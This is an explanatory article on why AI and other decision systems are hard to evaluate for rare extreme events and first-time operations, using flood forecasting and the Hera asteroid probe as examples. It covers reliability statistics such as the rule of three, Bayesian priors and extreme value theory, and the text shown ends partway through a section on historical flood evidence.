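# Assessing AI systems for rare extreme events and first-time operations

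## Why rare, single and new cases are hard to assess

It is hard to judge whether an AI system will work in a rare extreme event or a first-time operation because evaluators have seldom, or never, been able to watch it handle one. Flood forecasters, dam operators and spacecraft engineers all face this problem. They rely on decision systems, meaning software whose output is an action or directly guides one, such as a flood warning, a release of water or a command to fire a thruster. The problem is much the same whether engineers write the software by hand or train it on data. The critical cases, in which a wrong output causes the harm the system exists to prevent, make up a tiny share of what the system does.

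### A flood and a spacecraft

A warning system for a riverside town may run every day for decades, but much of its value depends on what it does before a very large flood. A 200-year flood has a return period of 200 years, meaning that floods at least that large occur 200 years apart on average and have a 0.5% chance of occurring in any one year. Hydrologists dislike such labels because people mistake them for a timetable, according to the US Geological Survey's guide *Floods*. Even if a 200-year flood happens this year, the chance of one next year is still 0.5%. The archived Wikipedia article *100-year flood* reports gaps of 37 to 192 years between 100-year floods on the Danube at Passau. Floods this rare lie in the tail of the river's probability distribution of flood sizes, the part that holds the rarest and largest values.

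The other example is Hera, a European Space Agency (ESA) probe now at the asteroid pair Didymos and Dimorphos. It is there to study what happened to Dimorphos after NASA's DART spacecraft struck it in 2022. According to GMV, which leads the consortium behind Hera's guidance and navigation system, the pair is 193.5 million km from Earth. A radio signal takes almost 11 minutes to cover that distance, so controllers cannot steer the probe away from a hazard as it appears. ESA's *Virtual flying lessons for Hera asteroid mission* describes onboard software that corrects the trajectory, estimates the risk of collision and can order an avoidance manoeuvre. The software's most ambitious mode begins within 2 km of Dimorphos, when the asteroid fills the camera's view and Hera has to navigate by features on the surface.

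According to *Autonomy for Space Robots* (Nesnas, Fesq and Volpe, 2021), a spacecraft must act alone when something in the craft or its surroundings changes in a way nobody could have predicted and it has to respond before its next contact with Earth. These conditions also make the autonomy hard to test, because if engineers could predict the change well enough to rehearse it in full, they could usually send the commands in advance and would not need the autonomy.

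### Learned models, physics-based models and ensembles

Weather and river forecasts come from two broad kinds of model. Physics-based models compute future conditions from equations of motion, energy and water, while learned models predict them from patterns in past data. The learned river-flow model AIFL is a neural network trained on four decades of reconstructed weather and on flow measurements from 18,588 river basins (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026, *AIFL*). The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a weather model of each kind and presents the learned one as a complement to the physics-based one.

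The difference between trained and physics-based weather models matters most for rare extreme events. Lerner and Cerf, writing for the University of California in 2025, said that about 40 years of weather data were available for training and that these data might leave out events such as 200-year floods. A flood of a kind missing from the data would be out of distribution for a trained model, meaning unlike the data it learned from. A physics-based model has no such training set and applies the same equations to large and small storms, but it contains approximations that developers have also checked mostly against ordinary weather.

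Either kind can produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same moment whose spread expresses uncertainty. In the physics-based version, forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starting conditions. In an example from *Understanding ensemble forecasting*, a guide by the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, six of 24 runs give more than 5 mm of rain, so forecasters put the chance at 25%. One outcome cannot show that 25% was right. Forecasters need a large set of such forecasts to check whether more than 5 mm fell on about a quarter of the occasions. Calibration is this agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and nobody has enough forecasts of 200-year floods to check it. A small ensemble also gives only coarse probabilities. With 50 equally weighted runs, the lowest chance above zero that a simple count can express is 2%.

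### How long a record would have to be

The shortage is easy to put into numbers. If a flood has a return period of T years, the chance that a given year passes without one is 1 − 1/T. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one in n years is

1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ.

The chance that a 50-year record contains at least one 200-year flood is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%, so more than three-quarters of such records contain none. For a 95% chance of at least one, the record length in years, n, must satisfy 0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires about 598 years. The same reasoning gives the chance of at least two floods, the minimum needed to compare events.

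| Years of record | Chance of at least one 200-year flood | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 40 | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 22.2% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 9.0% |
| 200 | 63.3% | 26.4% |
| 598 | 95.0% | 80.0% |

Forecasting systems have much shorter records than rivers do. Taccari and colleagues tested AIFL on the period from January 2021 to September 2024, and the chance that any one gauge recorded a 200-year flood in that time is under 2%. Using 2,003 gauges helps a great deal, but less than it would if floods at different gauges were independent. One storm can flood many neighbouring rivers, and their gauges then record something closer to one event than to many.

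The formula also makes assessment look easier than it is, because it assumes that the years are independent, as USGS treats them, and that the yearly chance of such a flood stays fixed. A new dam upstream changes that chance. New housing can too, although USGS notes that paving matters less in the largest floods, when the ground is already saturated. Hydrologists also don't know exactly how big a 200-year flood is on a given river. They estimate its size with formulas fitted to smaller floods and revise the estimate as data come in. Even a record that contains the flood supplies only one trial of the warning system, so the statistical bounds on the system's failure rate are very wide.

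### Rare, seen once, or without precedent

A 200-year flood is rare on any one river, but it recurs, so an evaluator who covers enough rivers or waits long enough will collect cases. The difficulty is a shortage of data, and evaluators can address this with longer records, pooling across places and careful extrapolation.

An event seen only once gives little evidence of how well a system performs. The meteorologist Gerard (2026) reported in *Record rainfall produces record flooding in eastern Florida* that the St Johns River near Cocoa, Florida, crested at 18.77 feet in November 2026. The previous record, from 1953, was 17.55 feet. Only this one crest can be used to test a forecasting system above the old record at that gauge, and it cannot show whether a good forecast came from skill or luck. Once developers adjust a system to do better on that event, the event no longer gives independent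 evidence. Similarly, DART's impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about 33 minutes, but researchers have only this one measurement, on one asteroid, of a technique that might someday have to work on another.

An operation that nobody has tried has no past success rate to estimate, but how new an operation is depends on how one describes it. In ESA's *Self-driving spacecraft set for planetary defence expedition* (2019), the engineer Massimo Casasco overstated the contrast between Hera and all other deep-space missions, which he said had "a definite driver back on Earth". Nesnas and colleagues list several earlier craft that navigated alone for limited periods, including Deep Space 1, which did so for three months of its cruise and through a 30-minute asteroid flyby. ESA's *Deep space first* (December 2026) made a narrower claim, calling Hera's change of course without ground supervision a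 first for a European deep-space mission. Hera's task therefore has precedents for its parts but not for the whole combination, close to a small moon of an asteroid.

Engineers can rehearse some parts of a first-time operation. Hera's developers did not have time before launch to test surface tracking as thoroughly as the spacecraft's other functions, so they tried it on craters during the flyby of Mars, according to ESA's *Hera asteroid mission tested self-driving technique at Mars* (2025). But a rehearsal elsewhere cannot test conditions unique to the destination. When the OSIRIS-REx probe touched the asteroid Bennu in 2020 to take a sample, its arm sank in about 50 cm, which Nesnas and colleagues describe as well beyond the expected depth. Engineers using a simulator based on the earlier expectation would have approved a controller designed for the wrong surface.

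### Frequency, performance and risk

Discussions of rare events often run together three quantities that need different evidence. One is how often the event comes. Another is how well the system does when it comes. The risk combines the two, and in the simplest form

yearly chance of a missed event = (yearly chance of the event) × (chance that the system misses it).

Suppose a system misses half of all 200-year floods. The yearly chance of a missed flood is 0.005 × 0.5, or 0.25%, and the chance of at least one over 50 years is about 12%. Multiplying the yearly chance by the damage from a missed flood gives the expected yearly loss.

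A very poor system can have a low risk figure if the event it handles is rare. Suppose one town's system misses 10% of 20-year floods, and another town's misses 90% of 200-year floods. The yearly chances of a missed flood are 0.5% and 0.45%, so the second town looks slightly safer, even though its system is nearly useless in the case the town bought it for. If a changing climate or a change upstream makes the flood twice as frequent, the risk also doubles, even though the software is the same. Frequency doesn't affect the risk of a planned first operation, such as Hera's close approach, because the controllers choose when it happens. The risk then depends entirely on how the system performs and how serious a failure would be.

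Testing a system only on extremes that occurred can hide a tendency to predict them too often. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026) compares a learned system with a physics-based model on 120 extremes of rainfall and temperature that occurred between 2021 and 2025. On a standard score for ensembles, the learned system did better at every lead time, by 13 to 25% for rainfall and 25 to 34% for temperature. But a system that predicted extremes far too often would be penalized only slightly in such a test, because the sample leaves out the ordinary weeks in which its warnings would have been false. The paper therefore limits its conclusion to performance when an extreme occurs, and does not extend it to the probabilities the system assigns to rare events in general.

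### Why a good average says little

Developers usually report an average score over all days and places, which rare events barely affect. If a river forecast is wrong by 1,000 cubic metres per second on the day of a great flood and by 10 on every other day of a 50-year record (about 18,262 days), the mean error is 10.05. Many scores square the errors before averaging, which gives large misses more weight, and the square root of that average is 12.4. A reader who saw only that number could not tell whether the forecast had missed disastrously once or been slightly worse every day.

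Real systems show the same gap, even for events far more common than a 200-year event. Liu, Boy and Makkonen (2026), in *TailWeather*, scored three leading weather-forecast systems on the year 2022. One day ahead, the typical temperature error was about 1 degree Celsius. They scored heatwave forecasts with the critical success index, which divides correct warnings by the sum of correct warnings, misses and false alarms, so a perfect system gets 1. Even at their best, about three days ahead, the systems scored below 0.5. Heatwaves were defined broadly, as at least three days above the local 90th percentile, and covered 4.6% of all days over land in the reference period 1991–2020.

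AIFL's results cover rarer events. Across the test gauges, its median bias was zero, and its median score on the modified Kling–Gupta efficiency, a common measure of river forecasts, was 0.66, where 1 is perfect. Yet it caught only 39 to 50% of floods with a return period of 1.5 years, depending on how the evaluators set the flood thresholds, and none with a return period of 20 years or more. (The paper's conclusion gives a figure of one-third for 50-year floods, which contradicts its own table of results.) The test counted a warning for the wrong day as a miss, though a town might still have found some of those warnings useful. With thresholds set separately for the model and the gauges, AIFL also had a false-alarm ratio of zero for floods of 10 years and above, and the ECMWF announcement presented the lack of false alarms as a sign of reliability. But its detection rate for those floods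 was also zero, so a system that never issues a warning would get the same two scores.

Taccari and colleagues attribute AIFL's low peaks to its training, which minimised squared error and so lowered its highest predictions. The model was thus both trained and evaluated on its average performance, and a better average would not necessarily have meant better warnings of large floods.

### Kinds of evidence

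Evaluators therefore have to look for other evidence about critical cases. Statistical theory limits what they can conclude from a failure-free record, a period or set of trials with no observed failure. Hydrologists extrapolate from ordinary floods to sizes that nobody has measured. Researchers remove the extremes from a model's training data to test whether it can still predict them. They also check forecasts against observed floods and record-breaking weather, though the conclusion can depend on which score they use. Simulations can cover storms and landings that have not happened, but the results depend on the simulator. Space agencies can learn from single flights of new control software and from long lists of missions rated as successes or failures. Where an activity has no record at all, operators can start with a small, reversible version and keep a fallback, a simpler and trusted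 mode that takes over when the new system goes outside set limits.

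## What a record with no failures, or one, can prove

A dam-release rule that has handled ten large floods without a mistake could be close to perfect, or it could fail in one flood out of five and have been lucky. A rule with that failure rate would get through ten floods about 11% of the time. Statisticians can't determine for certain which explanation is right, but they can calculate how high the failure rate would have to be before luck was no longer believable.

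### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in every trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce a record this good less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For a failure-free record it satisfies

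(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* applies this formula to small medical trials in which no patient suffers the harm doctors are watching for. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound on p is about 3/n. Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to learn it so that they would stop assuming a technique was safe because nothing had gone wrong in a limited number of operations.

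If the system failed once, the evaluator needs the chance of at most one failure in n trials, and the bound satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

For large n the solution is about 4.7/n, so a single failure raises the bound by more than half.

| Trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate, no failures | 95% upper bound, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% |
| 7 | 34.8% | 52.1% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
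| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |

A trial here means an occasion on which the system could have failed in the way that matters. If the system warns of 200-year floods, each such flood is a trial, and dry days do not count as trials. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses no more than 10% of these floods, an evaluator needs 29 floods with no misses, or 46 with one miss. A single river would take 5,800 years on average to produce 29 such floods.

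A single successful trial excludes only failure rates above 95%. If DART's impact on Dimorphos counts as one trial of asteroid deflection, it supports only the conclusion that the method's chance of success is above 5%. A method that works one time in ten would have had a 10% chance of producing the same result. Seven trials without a failure, about as many as a new spacecraft controller might get in orbit, are consistent with a failure rate as high as 35%.

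### One success and three priors

Most engineers would object that they know more about a system than that it worked once, and Bayes' rule lets them include that knowledge. An assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible success rates expressing their beliefs before the trial. For each success rate, they multiply the prior by the chance of the observed result at that rate, then rescale the products to sum to one. This gives the posterior, which expresses their beliefs after the trial.

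The Beta distributions, written (a, b), are a convenient family of priors. Using one is roughly like having already seen a successes and b failures. The expected success rate is a/(a + b), and observing a success raises it to (a + 1)/(a + b + 1).

| Prior | Expected success rate before the trial | After one success | After one failure | Success rate exceeded with 95% probability after one success |
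|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), no preference | 50% | 67% | 33% | 22% |
| (9, 1), optimist | 90% | 91% | 82% | 74% |
| (1, 9), pessimist | 10% | 18% | 9% | 4% |

All three assessors saw the same single trial, and their estimates still depend mostly on their priors. The optimist's estimate moved by one percentage point and the pessimist's by eight, which leaves them 73 points apart. It would take 150 successes in a row to bring them within five points of each other.

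Choosing a "neutral" prior doesn't solve this, because statisticians use more than one. After one success, the (1, 1) prior, which makes every success rate equally likely, gives 67%, while the (0.5, 0.5) prior gives 75%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* notes more generally that priors meant to carry no information can lead to conflicting conclusions when an event has never occurred.

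Assessors therefore have to defend their priors with evidence from outside the trial, such as the record of earlier systems built in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how much confidence such a record justifies. If all n systems produced by a development method have been good, and the assessor started with no preference, the expected chance that the next one is good is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 86% after five successes. They thought this figure was probably too high, because it assumes the new project is of the same kind as the earlier ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

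### How long a clean run would have to be

The same arithmetic requires a much longer record when the acceptable failure rate is very low. In civil aviation, the classic case, the requirement that Littlewood and Strigini describe as the most often quoted is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Even at that rate, one critical system would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

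In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test such software. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. A tester who ran one copy until it failed would wait 1,141,550 years on average. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but they thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten. A proper test would take even longer, because stopping at the first failure leaves a high chance of accepting a bad system or rejecting a good one.

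This calculation depends on the number of decisions, and a flight-control program makes at least ten a second. Butler and Finelli found that the testing time drops to 1.32 years for a program that receives one input a day, if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. A dam-release rule might be such a program. But its testers would need more than 400 million inputs, with each kind as common in the test as in reality, and they would have to invent the inputs for rare floods.

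Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean run says about the next one. Suppose a program has run for a time t₀ without failing and that failures arrive at a constant unknown rate λ. If the assessor treats all values of λ as equally likely beforehand, the posterior density is t₀e^(−λt₀), and averaging the chance of surviving a further time t over that density gives

chance of no failure in the next t = t₀/(t₀ + t).

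When t equals t₀, the fraction is one-half. A warning system that has run for 20 years without a failure therefore has a 50% chance of running another 20 without one, and about a 95% chance of getting through the next year. If it failed once in those 20 years, the same method squares the fraction, so the chance of no failures in the next 20 years falls to 25%.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that the flat prior behind these figures is rather unrealistic. They therefore asked what an assessor would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a program had a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the assessor had to start with an estimate of 46%. The test raised the estimate by only four percentage points, about as little as the single success moved the optimist's.

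*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the exact bound to driverless cars. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate) to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. By the 4.7/n rule, one death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

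Proving that the cars are better than people takes far more miles. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need 11 billion miles. If it were 5% lower, the test would need 215 billion. Common failures are much easier to measure, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

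A fleet of 10,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in less than seven weeks, so distance alone is no longer an obstacle for a large operator. But the evidence would arrive after release, too late to inform the release decision, which was the purpose of the test. For a single river, installing more flood-warning systems would not speed up the collection of evidence, because the river would not flood more often.

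One response is to avoid relying on software for more reliability than tests can show. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, did not let plant designers assume that safety-critical software had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each time it had to act. About 30,000 trials without a failure would support that figure at 95% confidence, which is feasible for a test programme. Designers had to get any further reliability the plant needed from separate safety mechanisms.

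### The worst prior that fits

A prior that expresses no knowledge gives weak conclusions, and few people could defend a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Strigini, Povyakalo, Zhao and others developed, the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below one in a thousand". The assessor then finds, among all the priors consistent with those beliefs, the one that gives the least favourable conclusion from the record, as Salako and Zhao explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022).

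A simple case shows what the method gains. It goes back to Strigini and Povyakalo, and Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, include it in a general solution. Suppose an assessor gives a program a 50% chance of containing no fault that could ever make it fail, and says nothing about how often it would fail otherwise. The program then handles k demands without failure. If a faulty program would have got through those k demands with probability u, the chance that this program handles k more is

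(0.5 + 0.5u²) / (0.5 + 0.5u).

The least favourable value of u is about 0.41, which gives 83%. The assessor can therefore claim at least an 83% chance of no failures in a second period of the same length as the first, compared with 50% under the flat prior. The claim never falls below 50%, however long the future period is, because a faultless program never fails.

A single failure invalidates this argument. It proves that the program has a fault, and because the assessor said nothing about faulty programs, the worst remaining prior puts the failure rate near 100% and the assessor can no longer claim any confidence. Salako and Muhammad show that a later run of successes can restore confidence only if the assessor states more beliefs, such as how likely the failure rate is to fall in each of several ranges, and that with some sets of beliefs even an endless run cannot restore it.

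The belief that a program has no faults is also hard to defend for a learned system. A short hand-written controller might have no faults, and its engineers might be able to prove much of that, but a flood forecaster trained on data is certain to miss some floods. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, assume that the failure rate of driverless-car software cannot be zero. They support this partly with a comparison of 16 leading pedestrian detectors, all of which still made errors.

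A conservative assessment that doesn't rely on the system possibly being faultless requires many more failure-free demands. Salako and Muhammad (2025) compare the conservative method with an ordinary flat prior on three claims, one of which is a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands. With the flat prior, 4,602 demands without failure are enough for any of the three. If the assessor keeps only three of the probabilities that the flat prior implies and assumes the worst case for everything else, the requirement rises to between 39,000 and 52,000, depending on the claim and on which probabilities they keep.

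Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that an assessment meant to be cautious can also be too optimistic. They consider a monitor that either allows a driverless car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes, and can therefore fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Until the monitor first fails, it makes no difference whether the log would record the kind of failure. After one failure, an assessor who knows only that the monitor failed can regain 95% confidence with enough further successes. An assessor with the same prior beliefs who knows which kind of failure it was may never regain it, because those beliefs include the possibility that a good monitor never fails in that way. The less informative log therefore leads to the more favourable verdict, which Salako and Muhammad call dangerously optimistic. They avoid this problem by having the assessor also state a minimum rate, however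 small, for each kind of failure. Flood agencies could have the same problem if they logged missed floods and false alarms together as errors.

The method is also less conservative than the word "conservative" suggests, because the worst prior for one question is not the worst for another. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao and colleagues, 2020) shows that an assessor who finds the worst prior for, say, the expected failure rate and then reuses it for a different claim will always err towards optimism.

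Another argument against using worst-case figures at all is that they can lead to bad decisions when someone uses them in a later calculation. For this reason, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Suppose an old warning system is known to miss 15% of large floods and a new one has caught ten out of ten. The 95% upper bound on the new system's miss rate is 26%, so a town that compared worst cases would keep the old system. But under a flat prior, the new system's expected miss rate is 8%, below the old system's 15%. Worst-case figures are more suitable for a regulator deciding whether a system meets a fixed standard than for a town choosing between two imperfect systems.

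### Dependent trials, updates and a changing climate

Every bound so far depends on independent trials, an unchanged system and unchanged conditions. Systems for rare events tend to violate all three.

Dependence between outcomes can make a record look much longer than it is. Suppose three storms cause floods at 300 gauges, and a system correctly warns of every flood. If the 300 warnings were independent, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 1%. If the system either catches a whole storm or misses it, there were only three trials, and the bound is 63%. Most real cases lie in between. Salako and Zhao have extended conservative Bayesian inference to test outcomes that may be dependent, including in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). According to Salako and Muhammad, that work showed that even small departures from independence can change the conclusion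 significantly.

The same problem undermines attempts to reach high reliability by combining several systems. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is about 3 in a trillion. Butler and Finelli point out that no feasible test can confirm the independence. In their example, three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and at least two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would allow. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder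 than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Extreme floods are hard for almost any model to forecast, so two models that agree on ordinary floods may well miss the same extreme one.

A software update breaks the second assumption. Strictly, the count of trials goes back to zero. Fixing a fault after a failure usually improves the system, but Littlewood and Strigini note that the harm a bad fix can do has no upper limit, and that only another long run without failures can show that a fix did no harm. Retraining a learned model is a larger change than most fixes, because it can alter the output for every input, including those that the old version handled well.

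However, keeping the old record is sometimes more cautious than discarding it. Salako and Muhammad cite Littlewood and Wright's finding that, after a failure and a repair, it is more conservative to keep the whole record and assume that the repair changed nothing. Starting again from zero would erase the failure along with the successes. Other researchers have worked out how much of an old record can carry over if the assessor has grounds to think that the new version is no worse. Suppose an assessor gives a 95% probability that the old version met its target and, independently, a 90% probability that the update did no harm. The assessor can then claim a probability of at least 85.5% that the new version meets the target, and most of the remaining doubt comes from the update.

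Changing conditions are harder to notice, because the software stays the same. *CUBICS* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate the performance of learned components in safety-relevant systems, treats failure rates as dependent on the situation and rejects a single overall rate. Suppose a system has handled 1,000 floods without a miss, of which 990 were moderate and ten were very large. The upper bound on its overall miss rate is 0.3%, but the bound for very large floods alone is 26%. If the system missed 26% of very large floods and none of the others, its overall miss rate would be 0.26%, within the bound. If a warmer climate then raised the share of very large floods from 1% to 3%, the overall miss rate would rise to 0.78%, well above the bound, even though the software had not changed. The benchmark can also change. In the figures that Kalra and Paddock used, the human death rate on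 American roads had fallen from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles since 1994.

Assessors can guard against such shifts by counting only trials that match the case they care about. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a driverless-car monitor judged on a single software version and only on dry daytime city driving, at signalled junctions and within a narrow range of speeds. Their hypothetical log still holds 50,000 decisions even then, because a car's monitor makes decisions all day. If a flood agency counted only very large floods that occurred in today's climate and were handled by the current version of its software, it would often have no trials left.

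## Estimating extremes from ordinary events

To extend a curve from recorded floods to larger ones, hydrologists use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that narrows the choice of curve. They usually use it to estimate how often floods occur, not how well a warning system performs. But AI researchers have recently used the same mathematics to estimate performance, by applying it to scores that measure how close a system comes to failing.

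### Why the largest values follow a known curve

Suppose a river's flow on any one day stays below some high level x with probability F(x), and that the days are independent. The chance that the flow stays below x on all d days of a year is F(x)ᵈ. When x is high, this is very close to exp(−N(x)), where N(x) = d × (1 − F(x)) is the average number of days a year above x. The yearly maximum therefore depends only on the tail of the daily distribution.

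N(x) could in principle fall in many different ways as x rises. But the largest flood in 50 years is also the largest of 50 yearly maxima, so a curve that fits the maxima of long periods must also fit the maxima of longer ones, after some shifting and stretching. Fisher and Tippett found in 1928 that only three families of curves have this property. Statisticians now write all three as one formula, the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution:

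chance that the yearly maximum is at most x = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}.

The part after the minus sign is N(x). The location μ is the level that the river exceeds once a year on average, and the scale σ sets how widely the maxima spread. The shape ξ determines how quickly floods become rarer as they get larger. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes the Gumbel distribution, exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/σ]}, and floods become about 2.7 times rarer each time the flow increases by σ. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, so floods become rarer more slowly and have no upper limit. When ξ is negative, floods cannot exceed μ − σ/ξ.

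Hydrologists can also use every flood above a high threshold u, which often gives them more than one a year. Dividing N(x) by N(u) gives the generalized Pareto distribution:

chance that a flood above u also exceeds x = [1 + ξ(x − u)/σᵤ]^(−1/ξ).

The shape ξ is unchanged, and the new scale is σᵤ = σ + ξ(u − μ). When ξ = 0, the chance is exp[−(x − u)/σ].

Both formulas are exact only in the limit of very long periods or very high thresholds. The standard proofs also assume that the values are independent and that their distribution never changes.

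### One river with different shapes

Take a river with a location of 1,000 and a scale of 200 cubic metres per second, the unit for all the flows in this example. Setting the GEV formula equal to 1 − 1/T and solving for x gives the T-year flood:

x = μ + (σ/ξ) × {[−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1},

or μ − σ × ln[−ln(1 − 1/T)] when the shape is 0.

| Return period (years) | Shape −0.2 | Shape 0 | Shape 0.2 |
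|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,070 | 1,070 | 1,080 |
| 10 | 1,360 | 1,450 | 1,570 |
| 50 | 1,540 | 1,780 | 2,180 |
| 200 | 1,650 | 2,060 | 2,880 |
| 1,000 | 1,750 | 2,380 | 3,980 |

The choice of shape hardly affects the 2-year flood, but changing it from 0 to 0.2 raises the 10-year flood by 8% and the 200-year flood by 40%. A town that assumed a shape of 0 and built a levee for 2,060 would expect water to go over the top once in 200 years. If the shape were really 0.2, water would go over the top about once in 38 years.

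Under the threshold formula with a shape of 0, a flood that has passed any given level has a 37% chance of rising at least 200 further. With a shape of 0.2, that chance is 40% for a flood that has passed 1,000 and 62% for one that has passed 2,000, so an operator has to leave more room above a flood that is already higher.

Fifty years of data are usually not enough to tell which curve is right. If the shape is 0, the largest flood will be between about 1,560 and 2,380 in nine out of ten 50-year records. If the shape is 0.2, the range is about 1,760 to 3,960. A largest flood of 2,000 would be unremarkable in either case.

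Even using all 50 yearly maxima gives an imprecise estimate of the shape. The usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.10 if the true shape is 0 and 0.11 if it is 0.2, so a 95% confidence interval extends roughly 0.2 either way. If the true shape is 0.2, the interval will include 0 more than half the time, and a hydrologist would need about 100 years of record for an 80% chance of ruling out 0.

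### How high to set the threshold

Lowering the threshold makes the estimate more precise because it includes more floods. But the added floods are moderate ones, for which the formula may not hold, so the estimate can be wrong even though it is more precise.

Paciorek and Cooley (2025), in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, measured this bias using 10,560 years of US weather simulated by a learned climate model. They fitted curves to the simulated rainfall and compared the results with the 1,000-year and 10,000-year amounts counted directly from the simulation. GEV curves fitted to yearly maxima gave estimates that were much too high, especially in the places with the most extreme rain. Pareto curves fitted to the 499 wettest days at each location gave estimates close to the direct counts. For temperature, both methods worked well at every threshold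 tested.

As Paciorek and Cooley raised the threshold for rainfall, the estimated shape fell. With 499 days above the threshold, 56% of locations had a negative shape, although earlier studies had mostly found positive ones. Paciorek and Cooley suspect that the earlier results came partly from the low thresholds researchers have to use when records are short, but they caution that their simulated rain may differ from real rain. Either way, real records are too short for their best method. The 499 days occurred once every 21 years on average, so a 50-year record would contain two or three such days.

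### The official American method

US federal agencies estimate flood frequencies with Bulletin 17C, which England, Cohn and colleagues (2018) set out in *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency*. Analysts take the logarithm of each year's largest flow and fit a log-Pearson type III distribution, which agencies have used since 1967, rather than the GEV. The distribution has a mean, a standard deviation and a skew, and the skew has much the same role as the shape in the GEV. England and colleagues acknowledge that floods do not follow any one known distribution. They kept this one because it is flexible and did well in tests and in decades of use, whereas the GEV is justified by a theorem about limits.

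The guidelines also cover ordinary events that carry no information about extremes. Orestimba Creek in California had no flow in 12 of the 82 years on record. Such years reveal little about large floods but can badly distort the fitted curve, partly because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Analysts therefore run a statistical test for unusually low values and keep them from influencing the upper end of the curve.

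At the high end of the record, analysts must keep every extraordinary flood, even one many times larger than the next largest. The figures for these floods are often the least accurate in the record, because debris and danger keep crews from measuring the largest flows directly. Hydrologists estimate them afterwards from high-water marks or by extending the gauge's calibration. The errors can exceed 25%, and in steep streams 100%.

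England and colleagues require at least 10 years of data. They want analysts to use every available kind of evidence for floods rarer than the 100-year flood. Beyond the 200-year flood, they think a gauge record generally needs support from regional data, rainfall records or geology.

### Pooling similar rivers

A single river's skew is sensitive to one or two large floods, especially in records shorter than 30 years. Bulletin 17C therefore combines it with a regional skew, estimated from many rivers, and gives more weight to whichever is more precise.

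Pooling with the same approach could change the estimates for the example river. Suppose its own record gives a shape of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.11, and nearby rivers give 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared standard error gives a combined shape of about 0.08, with a standard error below 0.05. If the location and scale stay the same, the estimated 200-year flood falls from 2,880 to about 2,300.

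That reduction is correct only if the river resembles its neighbours. If it drains steeper or more urban land, pooling could narrow the uncertainty range while moving the estimate further from the truth. Pooling also adds less information than the same number of independent gauges would, because neighbouring rivers share storms.

### Historical and geological evidence

There is often evidence of floods that no gauge measured. A town may have marked the height of a great flood on a wall, and floods leave sediment on terraces and scars on trees. Along Oregon's Crooked River, junipers that the flood of 1861–1862 pushed over have since grown upright branches. Harden, Ryberg and colleagues (2021) wrote a separate guide to such evidence, *Historical and Paleoflood Analyses for Probabilistic Flood-Hazard Assessments*, in cooperation with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

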